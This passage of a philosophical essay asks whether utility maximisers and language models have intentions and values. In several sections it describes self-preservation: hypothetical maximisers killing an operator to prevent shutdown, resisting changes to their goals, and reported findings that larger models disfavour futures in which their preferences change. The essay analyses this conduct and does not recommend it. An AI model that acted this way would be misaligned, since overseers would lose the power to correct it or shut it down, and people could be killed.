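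The desire and belief must also cause the action in the right way. In a counterexample of the kind Davidson gave, a man intends to shake as a signal to his accomplice, and the thought makes him so nervous that he shakes before he means to. A maximiser planning to burn down a warehouse might run its processors so hard that they overheat and set the warehouse on fire. Its goal and beliefs would have caused the fire, but not by making it choose to start one.

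Davidson later accepted that his account left out intentions that nobody has acted on yet, such as the intention to review a book that is still on the shelf. The American philosopher Michael Bratman starts with these. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), he gives the example of his intention to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday. It is part of an incomplete plan, so he has to work out how to get to the airport. He has also arranged to meet a friend that afternoon, which rules out the afternoon limousine but leaves the bus and a taxi. He won't normally reconsider flying on Sunday unless something relevant changes. For Bratman, a state that guides further reasoning, rules out options and resists reconsideration in this way is an intention, and no combination of desires and beliefs can take its place.

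### An agent with no need to commit itself

Bratman asks why people form intentions for the future instead of deciding everything when the time comes. One reason is that they are "not frictionless deliberators". Thinking takes time, so it helps to settle some questions in advance. Another is that they need to coordinate with other people and with their own later selves.

An ideal maximiser can think without using any time or effort. Suppose it calculates at nine o'clock that it should send its steel to the northern factory at noon. It then recalculates from scratch at every moment until noon. If the northern factory still comes out best, the agent sends the steel there, but the nine o'clock decision contributes nothing to this. That decision doesn't rule out the southern factory, because the agent calculates that factory's expected utility every time. It also leaves no details to settle,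 because the agent worked out the whole route at nine and will work it out again.

The maximiser would keep sending the steel north only because the same calculation kept giving the same answer, though an observer might think it was sticking to a plan. Bratman distinguishes this kind of stability from the kind that interests him, in which someone reasonably carries out a plan that he would have dropped if he had reconsidered it, which an ideal maximiser never does. Davidson compared an intention to an "interim report", a judgement based on what the agent currently believes, and this describes the maximiser's forecasts of its own actions very well.

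The need to coordinate doesn't clearly change this. The maximiser can order a furnace today for use tomorrow, because it knows its own goal and can predict that it will still want the furnace. It may have more trouble coordinating with other agents. A supplier that can't check the maximiser's calculations might want a promise, and a maximiser that recalculates everything will break a promise as soon as breaking it leads to more paperclips. It could pay a deposit that it would lose by breaking its word, but then it would only have a new reason to deliver, and still wouldn't have settled in advance whether to do so.

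On Bratman's account, an ideal maximiser could have a goal and pursue it perfectly without any intentions for the future. It could still act intentionally. When it sends the steel at noon, it does so in order to make paperclips, and on Davidson's first account that is enough to make the action intentional.

### Planning with limited time

No physical machine is an ideal maximiser. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) accepts that an agent with unlimited resources could perhaps recalculate at every instant. Real agents can't, and the longer they deliberate, the more likely the world is to change before they finish. The paper therefore proposes an agent that stores its plans separately from its beliefs and desires, a kind of design that AI researchers call a belief–desire–intention architecture.

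Suppose a limited paperclip maximiser has adopted a plan to build a steel mill by a river. One part of the program looks for ways to complete the plan, such as places to buy bricks. Another detects new opportunities, such as an offer to buy the river's water. A filter discards this offer without weighing it up, because the mill needs the water. But an override can make the program reconsider if something important happens, such as the river drying up. The program then compares the remaining options and adds its choice to the plan.

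The designers have to decide how easily to trigger the override. Suppose that reconsidering the mill uses computing time worth 200 paperclips, and that a better plan, if there is one, would produce 1,000 more. After a small change in the price of steel, there is a better plan one time in ten, so reconsidering gains 100 paperclips on average and loses 200. The agent should therefore ignore small changes. After a large change, there is a better plan half the time, so reconsidering gains 500 on average, and the agent should do it. An agent that follows this policy will sometimes build a mill that it would have abandoned if it had reconsidered, which is what Bratman means by commitment.

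Some philosophers object that when a generally useful habit leads someone to carry out a bad plan, the habit's usefulness doesn't make that action rational. This objection matters less for a machine whose designers only want the policy with the best overall results. Bratman suggests that judging habits purely by their results may suit artificial planners better than it suits people.

Researchers have built such agents since the 1980s. According to *Planning Agents*, the first working belief–desire–intention system was PRS, which Georgeff and Lansky described in 1987. In 1990, Cohen and Levesque gave a logical definition of intention as "choice with commitment". *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) lists some of what this involves, including that agents track whether their attempts are succeeding and need not intend every side effect they expect.

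This reply to Bratman's difficulty is convincing for any machine anyone could build. It implies that faster computers would reduce the need for commitments but never remove it, since reconsidering would take less time but still take some. A paperclip maximiser spanning many star systems would need commitments however fast it could think, because its parts would wait years for each other's messages.

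Ashton and Franklin (2025) argue in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* that an agent can act intentionally without planning. They compare agents that learn by trial and error, and then look up what to do in each situation, to people acting from habit. A driver who brakes at a red light without thinking still brakes intentionally. They also cite a legal definition of intention that requires only that the agent wants a result, believes that the action might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. It is unclear whether an agent that looks up its actions has such a belief, since it has no model of what its actions lead to.

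### Commitment inside a language model

Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, looked for something like Bratman's commitments inside a language model that writes code. They gave the model lists of two to four small tasks, such as checking a list for palindromes, and found 122 components whose combined activity represented the task the model was about to start. They could correctly describe this activity in words about 60% of the time at the end of the previous line of code, and over 90% of the time a few steps before the model began the new task. When they copied the activity into a program in another language, the model carried out the same task in up to 96% of cases, using different code.

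The representation also lasted while the model was working on the task. This was puzzling, because the model's design doesn't let it carry an internal state forward through a long piece of text. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that it works out its goal afresh at each step by comparing the instructions with what it has written so far. Halfway through a task, they changed which instructions the 122 components read, and the model switched to a different task.

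If they are right, the model resembles the ideal maximiser in one respect, since it doesn't rely on having decided earlier. Any stability in its plans comes from the text in its context. Sen Sharma and colleagues also report that models of this size don't reliably keep to a goal when something unexpected gets in the way, so the evidence for commitment in Bratman's sense is incomplete.

Models that reason at length before acting seem to settle on a choice. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tracked which action a model favoured as it reasoned. The favoured action changed six times on average before settling, usually around the middle of the reasoning. Before that point, 68% of the sentences were about understanding the situation, compared with 29% afterwards. This looks like someone making a decision and then working out the details, though a preference could also stop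 changing without functioning as a plan.

### If the outcome were guaranteed

Bratman's account concerns what an agent has settled on for later. Computer scientists have also tried to define the intention with which an agent acts, and their definitions apply even to an ideal maximiser. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) starts from the idea that someone intends a result of his action if he would not have acted had the action made no difference to that result. In the paper's example, Louis wants to kill his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, so he plants a bomb at a table where Rufus is having lunch with Sibella. Louis wouldn't plant the bomb if Rufus were going to die anyway, but he still would if only Sibella were. So he intends to kill Rufus but not Sibella.

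Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, build on this. On their definition, an agent that does *a* intends an outcome O if there is some alternative *b* that would be at least as good for the agent, provided that O were guaranteed to happen anyway:

EU(*a*) ≤ EU(*b*, with O fixed as *a* would make it)

In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose the insurance pays £20,000 and the garage is worth £8,000 to him, so the fire gains him £12,000. If he were certain to get the money without a fire, doing nothing would gain him £20,000, so he wouldn't start the fire. He therefore intends to get the money. If Alice's car were certain to be destroyed anyway, doing nothing would still gain him £0, so he would still start the fire. He foresees the loss of the car but doesn't intend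 it.

Ward and colleagues draw this as a diagram, with a square for the decision, circles for the outcomes and a diamond for Bob's utility. Arrows run from causes to effects:

- decision → insurance money → utility
- decision → Alice's car

No arrow leads from the car to Bob's utility, because he doesn't care about the car and it doesn't help him get anything he cares about. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if the outcome lies on a path from the agent's decision to its utility. The same condition applies to an earlier formal definition of instrumental goals. For example, a robot that resists being switched off because it has to fetch coffee intends both to stay on and to fetch the coffee.

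The full definition must handle mixed motives. Suppose Alice gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to pay less tax, but wouldn't give for any one of these benefits alone. If one benefit were guaranteed whether or not she gave, she might still give for the other two. Ward and colleagues therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes that, if all were guaranteed, would remove her reason to give. This set doesn't include the newsletter she also receives from the charity.

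They also correct a fault in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account, under which an agent intends the best result it thinks possible among those it is trying to influence. Suppose a video app gains utility when people watch, and gains most when someone happens to fall asleep with it running. The earlier definition implies that the app intends people to fall asleep, even though it can't make them do so. Under the new definition, agents can intend only what they believe they can cause.

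*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts Ward and colleagues' definition because it concerns behaviour and doesn't require a theory of the machine's mind. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) proposes an "intention quotient", which makes intention a matter of degree for agents that don't act optimally. It also reports that two leading researchers called the attempt to find a formal definition of intention "the road to hell", and that there is still no agreed definition.

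### Testing trained systems

An observer can apply the test by guaranteeing an outcome and seeing whether the system changes what it does. Ward and colleagues first applied it to results from CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. Researchers had trained one program on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin directly in front of it, the program still went on to the end of the level, so getting the coin wasn't its reason for going there. Another program, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end once it had the coin, so by this test it had intended to get the coin.

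They then tried the test on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023. When a user who might be having a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, the model told the user to call for emergency help and not to treat the problem at home. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended aspirin. By this definition, the model had intended to get the user medical help.

In another conversation, they told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It dropped hints about yellow fruit, stopped once the user said the word, and kept trying if the user said "apple" instead. They then told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". It steered the user first to "monkey" and then to "banana", so it passed the test for intending a means as well as an end.

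In one awkward result, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user asked again and said they already knew how to make C-4. Read literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user mentioned C-4. Alternatively, it may have known all along, and the mention of C-4 may have led it to give more weight to avoiding harm.

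The method has a serious weakness when applied to language models. The only way to guarantee an outcome in these conversations was to tell the model it would happen, and the extra sentence could change the model's behaviour for other reasons. The results also come from only a handful of conversations, so they illustrate how the test works but are weak evidence of how often models have particular intentions.

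The behavioural test is also easy to pass. A thermostat leaves the heating off if the room is warm anyway, so by this test it seems to intend to warm the room. Ward and colleagues accept that their test covers a very broad range of systems, and recommend it mainly for those that behave much like utility maximisers. They prove that, for a perfect maximiser that changes its behaviour only to gain utility, the test gives the same answer as the definition based on beliefs and goals.

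### What the three agents intend

A paperclip maximiser plainly intends to make paperclips, since it would have no reason to run a factory if the same paperclips were going to exist anyway. Suppose it also takes apart a living person for the iron in their body, which is enough for about four one-gram paperclips. Even if the person were going to die anyway, the agent would still take the iron, because leaving the body alone would mean about four fewer paperclips. It therefore foresees the death but doesn't intend it.

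Suppose an operator is about to switch off the paperclip maximiser. If it does nothing, it will make no more paperclips. If it kills the operator, it will make a million, minus ten for the steel in the weapon. If the operator were going to die anyway, it could do nothing and make the full million. It therefore intends the operator's death as a means to making paperclips. The power and pain maximisers would also intend the death, to keep gaining power or causing pain.

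| What the agent causes | Paperclip maximiser | Power maximiser | Pain maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| a death, by taking the body's atoms | foresees | foresees | foresees |
| an operator's death, to prevent shutdown | intends as a means | intends as a means | intends as a means |
| pain that keeps workers at their machines | intends as a means | intends as a means | intends as an end and a means |
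| animals' pain in a simulation run for information | foresees | foresees | intends as an end |

The pain maximiser differs from the others mainly in the last two rows, but the paperclip maximiser can intend pain too. It might use electricity to run a pain signal that keeps its workers from stopping. If the workers were going to feel the pain anyway, it would leave the signal off to save electricity.

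A power maximiser intends to gain control, but whether it also intends to weaken its rivals depends on how it measures power. The earlier agent gave up 2 of its 8 units to destroy 6 of its rival's 8, which raised its share of the total to 75%. If the rival had been going to lose those 6 units anyway, the agent could have done nothing and held 8 of the remaining 10, or 80%. It attacked in order to cause the loss, so it intended the loss. An agent that scores only the amount it holds might steal the rival's 6 units. It would then intend to have the units and merely foresee that the rival would lose them. But if it attacked a rival that was about to rob it, it would intend to weaken that rival as a means of keeping its own units.

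Small details can change these answers. Suppose the agent uses a gas that knocks the operator out at once and kills them an hour later. The gas prevents the shutdown only by making the operator unconscious. If the operator were going to die in an hour anyway, the agent would still need the gas, so by the test it doesn't intend the death.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find the same difficulty in the loop version of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and someone can divert it onto a loop of track where it will hit one person and stop. If their model treats being hit and dying as separate events, whoever diverts the trolley intends to hit the person but not to kill him, whereas if it treats them as a single event, whoever diverts the trolley intends the death.

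A utility function scores whole outcomes without dividing them into events, so it doesn't settle which model to use. The answer has to come from how the agent represents the world. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) defends a related point in logic, that an agent can intend one thing without intending another even if it knows the two always happen together. The maximiser may know that nobody survives being taken apart and still intend only to get the iron.

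### Does the difference matter morally?

According to the doctrine of double effect, an act with good and bad effects can be permissible if the good effects outweigh the bad and the agent does not intend the bad ones, either as an end or as a means. This would explain why people are less willing to approve of pulling the lever when the trolley has to hit someone to stop.

The doctrine of double effect doesn't excuse the paperclip maximiser for deaths it foresees but doesn't intend, because a few paperclips don't outweigh a life. The doctrine would matter more for a maximiser with a better goal. An agent that scored only the number of people alive would kill one person to save five, whether the death was a means or a side effect, because the same number would survive either way. To make it respect the doctrine, its designers would have to build the distinction between means and side effects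 into what it scores or restrict what it may do.

Critics doubt that so much can depend on the distinction between means and side effects. The philosopher Philippa Foot imagined explorers trapped in a flooding cave because a fat man is stuck in the entrance. If they blow him up with dynamite, it would be absurd for them to say they intended only to remove him and merely foresaw his death. The maximiser with the slow gas could make the same excuse. Other critics, including Judith Jarvis Thomson and T. M. Scanlon, argue that we learn about a person from their intentions, but that whether an act is permissible normally depends on the reasons for and against it.

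The law also often gives little weight to the distinction between intending a harm and foreseeing it. Someone who blows up a plane to collect the insurance may not want the passengers to die, but Ward and colleagues note that the deaths count as "indirectly" intended under a broader legal notion, because they were almost certain to follow. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure blame without considering intention, by how much more likely an action made the harm than an alternative would have, with less blame if the alternative meant giving something up. By that measure, the maximiser is almost entirely to blame for killing someone for iron, unless we count the four paperclips it would otherwise lose as a serious loss.

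Foreseen deaths therefore seem nearly as bad as intended ones when the agent kills for something trivial. The distinction still helps predict what the agent will do next. If its first attempt to kill the operator fails, it will try again because it needs the operator out of the way, but it has no reason to go after the people below the dam if they escape in time.

### Intentions without a mind

A critic may say that talk of such an agent's intentions is only a figure of speech. We say that a computer "wants" a password without thinking that it wants anything. Perhaps an agent must be conscious to intend something, or perhaps its internal states must have a meaning of their own. The word "paperclip" in a book is about paperclips only because people use it that way, and the same might be true of a label inside a machine. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* takes a similarly sceptical view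 of the words that language models produce.

Functionalists reply that a state is an intention because of what it does. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes how researchers apply this idea to language models by listing what beliefs, desires and intentions normally do, then looking for an internal state that does one of these things. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) look at both a model's internal representations and its dispositions to act. They argue that language models meet key conditions of several leading theories of representation, including theories based on what information a state carries and what causes it.

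The reply to the worry about meaning is stronger for a paperclip maximiser than for a language model. A language model learns most of its words from people who already mean something by them. Real paperclips would trigger a maximiser's internal label for them through its cameras, and the label would guide its machines in making more. If the maximiser mistook a hairpin for a paperclip, it would have a reason to correct the mistake, even if nobody was there to interpret the label.

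The objection that intentions require consciousness is harder to dismiss. People do many things intentionally without thinking about them, which suggests that an agent needn't be conscious of each intention. But the philosopher Markus Schlosser, on whom Ashton and Franklin rely for this point, requires that the agent could become conscious of the intention or consciously formed a relevant one in the past. A machine without consciousness would meet neither condition. A functionalist would have to reject these conditions, and could point out that an unconscious maximiser would still distinguish means from side effects in everything it did.

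If the critic is right, we need another word for what the maximiser has, but we would still make the same predictions about whom it would kill and why. The choice of word matters more for blame. Many people think it makes no sense to blame something that experiences nothing, however carefully it planned a death, and they would instead blame the people who built it.

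## Does a utility-maximising agent have values?

A paperclip maximiser would give up a city for slightly more paperclips, so it values paperclips in at least a thin sense. An agent's values in this sense are whatever it seeks. In the thick sense, they are only what it judges worth wanting and can defend with reasons. A smoker who wishes she had never started seeks cigarettes every day, but she doesn't value them in the thick sense.

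When writers on AI risk call a paperclip maximiser's values alien, they usually mean values in the thin sense. They want to predict what it would do with the world's steel, and they need only its utility function for that. Readers get confused when they assume the thick sense and conclude that the machine has an opinion about paperclips or has considered human morality and rejected it.

### A rival ranking, or only facts

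Yudkowsky's Arbital entry describes a paperclip maximiser's thinking in two ways. Both start from the point that words like "better" and "ought" rank things. For example, "It is better to go out than to stay in" ranks going out above staying in.

On the simpler description, the maximiser has its own ranking, "leads to more paperclips", which it uses in its reasoning as we use "better" in ours. This makes it look like an opponent in a moral argument. If human values are better justified, why doesn't such an intelligent opponent notice? One could answer that "better justified" is also a ranking, of value systems, and that the maximiser ranks value systems by how many paperclips they lead to. But then we can ask which way of ranking value systems is better justified, and so on endlessly.

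Yudkowsky thinks a deeper description is that the maximiser deals only with questions of fact. It works out how many paperclips an action would lead to, and which action would lead to a great many. When it takes a person apart for their atoms, it has worked out that doing so leads to more paperclips. The victim could agree with that conclusion, and the maximiser isn't denying that human life matters when it acts on it.

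If this is right, nobody can learn anything about morality by watching the machine. Suppose a superintelligence reviews its own code and writes a successor that also makes paperclips. This isn't evidence that making paperclips is as reasonable as helping people, because the machine compared versions of the code only by how many paperclips each would lead to, and never assessed whether the goal was justified. Arguing with the machine about right and wrong would also be pointless, since only evidence about paperclips could change its plans.

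The facts-only description leaves out the rule the machine uses to choose an action. A library could hold the correct answers to all the machine's questions without producing any paperclips. The paperclip minimiser, which acts to make the number of paperclips as small as possible, could use the same questions and answers. The two machines differ in their rules for choosing an action, and no fact about paperclips supplies either rule. An agent with such a rule has values in the thin sense, even if all its thinking is about facts. To have values in the thick sense, it would also need some view of whether the rule is a good one.

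### Wantons and willing addicts

Harry Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, distinguished wanting to do something from wanting to have a desire. A doctor who treats drug addicts might want to feel their craving so that he can understand it, without wanting it to make him take the drug. Frankfurt thought that a person must also want a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act, which he called a second-order volition. He called an agent that has desires but no second-order volitions a "wanton". In his view, all nonhuman animals with desires and all very young children are wantons. A wanton can be an excellent reasoner and plan carefully how to get what it wants, but it doesn't care which of its desires it acts on.

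Frankfurt imagined three addicts with the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict hates it and always loses the struggle against it. The wanton addict may also have conflicting desires, but he doesn't care which one he acts on. The willing addict is delighted with his condition, and if his craving began to fade, he would do what he could to renew it.

A paperclip maximiser that has no model of itself is clearly a wanton. One that can rewrite itself is harder to classify, because it protects its desire for paperclips much as the willing addict protects his craving. Frankfurt did not restrict the grounds for second-order volitions, and he allowed that people may form them capriciously. So if we read his definition literally, a maximiser that wants its desire for paperclips to keep guiding its actions is not a wanton.

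However, the maximiser would give up that desire for one extra paperclip. Suppose it will make 1,000,000 paperclips if it keeps its goal, and a reliable rival offers to make 1,000,001 if the maximiser stops production and starts to love staples instead. The maximiser would accept. Compare a mother who could take a pill that would end her love for her son but give him a slightly better life. She might take it for his sake, but most parents would feel that they were losing something that mattered in itself. The maximiser would lose nothing it cares about. If the same number of paperclips were certain to exist anyway, it would have no reason to go on wanting them. It therefore resists being changed only as a means to more paperclips, not because it has a stance on its goal.

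As the story is usually told, Gandhi's refusal of the pill that would make him want to kill doesn't show such a stance either, because his reason is that people would die. The real Gandhi would presumably also have thought it wrong to become a murderer, but the argument doesn't depend on this, which is why it applies so easily to a machine.

Designers could try to supply the missing stance by giving the maximiser extra points for wanting paperclips. It would then turn down the rival's offer. But the American philosopher Gary Watson raised an objection to Frankfurt in *Free Agency* (1975) that suggests this would achieve little. Watson asked why someone couldn't be a wanton about second-order desires too, since they are only more desires, and adding them gives none of the competing desires special authority. Frankfurt had said that a decisive commitment settles the matter at every higher level.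 Watson replied that a desire would then get its authority from the commitment, not from the levels of desire above it. The redesigned machine would pursue both paperclips and the desire for them, without having judged either worth wanting.

### Wanting and valuing

Watson holds that to value something is to think it good, and that people can want things they don't think good. For example, a mother may have a sudden urge to drown her screaming baby in the bath without seeing any good in it. Watson identifies people's values with the principles and ends that, when calm and honest with themselves, they would say make a life good and defensible.

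He uses decision theory to contrast two pictures of reasoning. In the first, which he takes from Hume, something other than reason gives each outcome its initial score, and reason then works out the probabilities and the best action. In the second, which he takes from Plato, reason also sets the scores, by judging what is worth having. An expected-utility maximiser fits Hume's picture exactly, because its utility function supplies the scores and it never reasons about whether they are right.

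The maximiser always does what it ranks highest, but this does not make it an ideal valuer. People often fail to do what they think best, and Watson says they act freely when what moves them agrees with what they judge good. The maximiser has only one ranking, so it has no separate judgment of what is good that could approve or condemn what moves it. If we asked why it wanted paperclips, it could explain how its designers had built it, but not what was good about paperclips. It might tell us that they were beautiful if that would lead to more of them, so its words would be poor evidence that it valued them.

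People can also run out of reasons for their values, and someone who says that suffering is bad may have nothing to add when asked why. Watson accepts that nobody can step back from all their values at once, because criticising some means relying on others. But people can use one value to question another, as when someone gives up an old loyalty because it has become unfair to others. A maximiser with a single final goal has no other value it could use to question that goal. Adding goals to its utility function wouldn't be enough to change this, since an agent could give exact weights to friendship, knowledge and fairness without ever asking whether the weights were right.

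### Could an agent revise its final goal?

If a maximiser could come to see its goal as mistaken, it would be much closer to having thick values. The usual view is that it would never change its final goal, because it judges every change by that goal. Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, calls this the "finality argument" and rejects it. He thinks a sufficiently general AI could decide for itself what to aim at, because its goal depends on how it understands the world. He notes that this is what philosophers mean by autonomy, whereas engineers call a machine autonomous if it can work without supervision.

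The meaning of the agent's goal depends partly on how the agent understands the world, which is the problem Taylor raised about what counts as a paperclip. Totschnig adds that even specifying the alloy, shape and size wouldn't settle it, because terms such as "metre" rest on scientific theories that could turn out to be wrong. The agent would then be like someone today with instructions about phlogiston, a substance that chemists once believed in. It would have to decide whether to follow what the writers meant or what they would have meant if they had known better. Totschnig argues that nobody can predict what it would decide, so for practical purposes the agent would be setting its own goal. This seems to credit the agent with too much independence, since a builder who has to interpret an unclear plan makes real choices but is still trying to follow the plan.

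Totschnig also makes the bolder claim that a general intelligence would understand what goals are, including that a goal has force only if some value supports it. It would therefore adopt only goals that it found valid. Philosophers have located the source of values in the objective world, in reason, in evolution and in the individual will, and he expects the AI to change its original goal whichever of these views is right. He concludes that both the fear of a paperclip AI and the hope of a permanently obedient one are unfounded.

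The weak step in Totschnig's argument is from knowing that a goal is unjustified to dropping it. A paperclip maximiser would drop its goal only if that led to more paperclips. The argument works for an agent that already wants its goals to be justified, that is, one with thick values, but it doesn't show that every general intelligence has such values. If some do, they would be harder to predict than a maximiser, because someone might persuade them to give up their goals.

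*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a reply by the computer scientist Louise Dennis (2020) in the same journal, agrees that AI systems may well change their utility functions, but for more ordinary reasons. No agent has a perfect model of the world, so it might do something that changes its utility function without expecting to. An agent with little time might also settle for an action that is good enough, or avoid a risk even when that lowers its expected utility, whereas the finality argument assumes an agent that never does either.

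Dennis also doubts that a fixed utility function rules out full autonomy. She describes a system that always tries to serve humanity but chooses its lesser goals as it goes along. It might maximise paperclips until there are enough, then make something else. Its highest goal never changes, so Totschnig would presumably deny that it is fully autonomous, but many people who watched it would disagree. She adds that designers might be able to impose values on a system, for example as rules that can block its choices, and that such a system could be fully autonomous and friendly.

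Neither part of this reply gives the paperclip maximiser thick values. An agent whose goal changes by accident hasn't reconsidered it, just as a person whose personality changes after a blow to the head hasn't changed their mind. In the system that serves humanity, paperclips were only an instrumental goal. The example does show that a fixed utility function can produce flexible and apparently thoughtful behaviour, so such behaviour is weak evidence of thick values.

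### Values that evolved

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen traces values to what living things need. An organism has to keep rebuilding itself or it dies. Natural selection has therefore given organisms what he calls "vicarious selectors", internal mechanisms that reject a bad option before it can kill them. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry that might be poisonous. People have a vast number of these mechanisms, from taste and fear to a sense of fairness. They often conflict, and nothing combines them into a single score.

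Heylighen says that language models have "acquired preferences" but not "inherent values", because AI systems don't rebuild themselves. He also argues that intelligence can't work without values to pick out what is relevant. A chess game with 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has about 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences, far too many to check. A paperclip maximiser that tried to list every possible obstacle, from termites to sunspots, would never finish. He concludes that a machine that pursues only one utility function could hardly become dangerous.

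Chess fits this conclusion poorly. The best programs examine only a tiny fraction of possible games, using learned estimates of which positions are promising, and all those estimates serve the single goal of winning. Heylighen's argument rules out a maximiser that checks every possibility, but not one that has learned good shortcuts.

Inherent values in his sense are also thin rather than thick, but they have a history that has made them steer the organism towards what keeps it alive. A bacterium that swims towards food has them, though it makes no judgements. Of the three maximisers, the power maximiser would look most like an organism, since it has to survive to stay in control. But its concern for survival would come from its utility function, not from natural selection.

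### One quantity as a system of values

A system of values may consist of maximising a single quantity. In his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith says that the paperclip maximiser looks a lot like a total utilitarian, who thinks the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing. With enough power, a utilitarian would in theory act like a pleasure maximiser and replace people with something that produces pleasure more efficiently.

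Few people would deny that utilitarians have values. Mill argued for utilitarianism and answered his critics. Someone else might give it up after imagining a surgeon who kills one patient and uses the organs to save five. A utilitarian can hold the view for reasons, and that makes it a value in the thick sense, although it concerns only one quantity. If a utilitarian built a pleasure maximiser, the machine would rank outcomes as she does, but without her reasons.

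Carlsmith himself draws a different lesson. He thinks human values are more than a better pattern to fill the universe with, and that "nice" agents also give some weight to what other agents want. He imagines kind, law-abiding people whose one quirk is spending their money on paperclips, which they stack in their backyards. Liberal societies tolerate stamp collectors and fans of noise music, and he sees no reason to treat these people differently. If they honestly acquired most of the universe and filled it with paperclips, he would call that a catastrophic waste, but very different from a machine killing everyone and taking their things.

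The people in this story could value paperclips in the thick sense. They could explain to their neighbours why they like them, and they would stop if the hobby hurt anyone. So it is possible to value paperclips, and the maximiser must lack values for some other reason. Designers could make it far safer by adding respect for people's lives and property to its utility function, but it still wouldn't have judged that such respect was worth having.

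### Preferences in language models

Experiments can partly answer whether existing AI systems have values. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, using pairs from a list of 500 outcomes such as "You receive a pet parrot". They asked about each pair in both orders, because models sometimes favour whichever option comes first.

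They then looked for a utility function that would explain each model's choices. Since models don't always answer the same way, they treated the utility of each outcome as a random quantity with a mean μ and a variance σ². The probability that a model prefers x to y is then

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ turns a number into a probability between 0 and 1. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0 and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

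Such a function predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. In the largest models, preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes, compared with 25% for random choices. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at its expected utility. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option over 60% of the time.

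Later work casts doubt on how far this consistency extends. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, point out that it is easy to fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices, and ask whether the preferences carry over to new cases. They took outcomes from the same list and had another model write six variations on each, three with less of what made it attractive and three with more. After checking these seven-version "ladders", they kept 100. They compared every version with 30 other outcomes, 20 times each. A model with coherent preferences should choose the ladder's outcome at least as often each time it gets better.

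The table shows how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models passed this test, out of 3,000 combinations of a ladder and a comparison outcome.

| Model | Without reasoning first | With reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The largest model did worse than the middle one, so coherence didn't consistently grow with size. Time to reason mattered more than size. The test is strict, since a model fails a ladder if its rate of choosing the outcome drops from 50% to 48% at a single step. It can also be too lenient, because a model that ignored all the variations would pass. A model with unusual but consistent preferences might fail, because another model, GPT-5.5, checked which versions counted as better.

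Models' preferences also change with the setting. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) examines how the context in which people use a model changes its preferences. It lists earlier studies in which models' answers to questionnaires shifted with the language of the prompt, the order of the questions or the format of the answers. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) found only a weak correlation between the values models showed in short answers and in long ones.

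Nearly all of this concerns values in the thin sense. Mazeika and colleagues provide good evidence that large models' choices have some order, but the other studies show that this order is patchy and depends on the situation. A model can therefore have thin values without being much like an expected-utility maximiser.

A few results also bear on the thick sense. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, but Mazeika and colleagues note that it may deny such a preference if asked directly. By Watson's standard, a preference an agent would disown isn't one of its values. The weak link between short and long answers also counts against thick values, because someone who values something should rely on it both when choosing and when arguing. On the other hand, the gain from reasoning could mean that models correct their first reactions by thinking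 about them, though Ajayi and colleagues measured choices and not the quality of the reasons.

Larger models were also more averse to futures in which their own preferences had changed, especially their strong ones. This may reflect a stance on their values, but an agent that cared only about the outcomes would also dislike such futures. The result also covers only stated preferences, and doesn't show that models resist retraining.

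Even sincere moral language might not show that an agent has values. Watson describes people who grew up believing that divorce is wicked and may still feel guilty about it when they no longer see any reason to stay married. Upbringing can therefore leave someone with an attitude that sounds like a value but isn't one. None of these experiments was designed to test whether a model trained on human writing has only attitudes of this kind or has, like many adults, come to endorse some of what it was taught.

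### Does it matter what the agent wants?

Watson insists that the difference between wanting and valuing doesn't depend on what is wanted. Two people can want the same thing, one because she thinks it good and the other against his better judgement. If so, pain and power are no more suitable as values than paperclips are. How grotesque a goal seems from outside may also be a poor guide to whether an agent values it. Watson remarks that someone who had never craved tobacco would find it incomprehensible to finish a good meal by inhaling the fumes of a burning weed.

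Still, people would probably describe the three maximisers differently. Power is the easiest to see as a value, because it has so many uses and many people come to want it for its own sake. The language models tested by Mazeika and colleagues moderately favoured outcomes that gave them power without coercion, while most of the larger ones disfavoured outcomes that gave them coercive power. Cruelty and lust for power are familiar vices, but there is no common word for an excessive desire for paperclips. Carlsmith similarly distinguishes preferences that are "actively evil" from those that are "merely meaningless". He would leave peaceful paperclip makers alone but wouldn't let sadists use their backyards as torture chambers.

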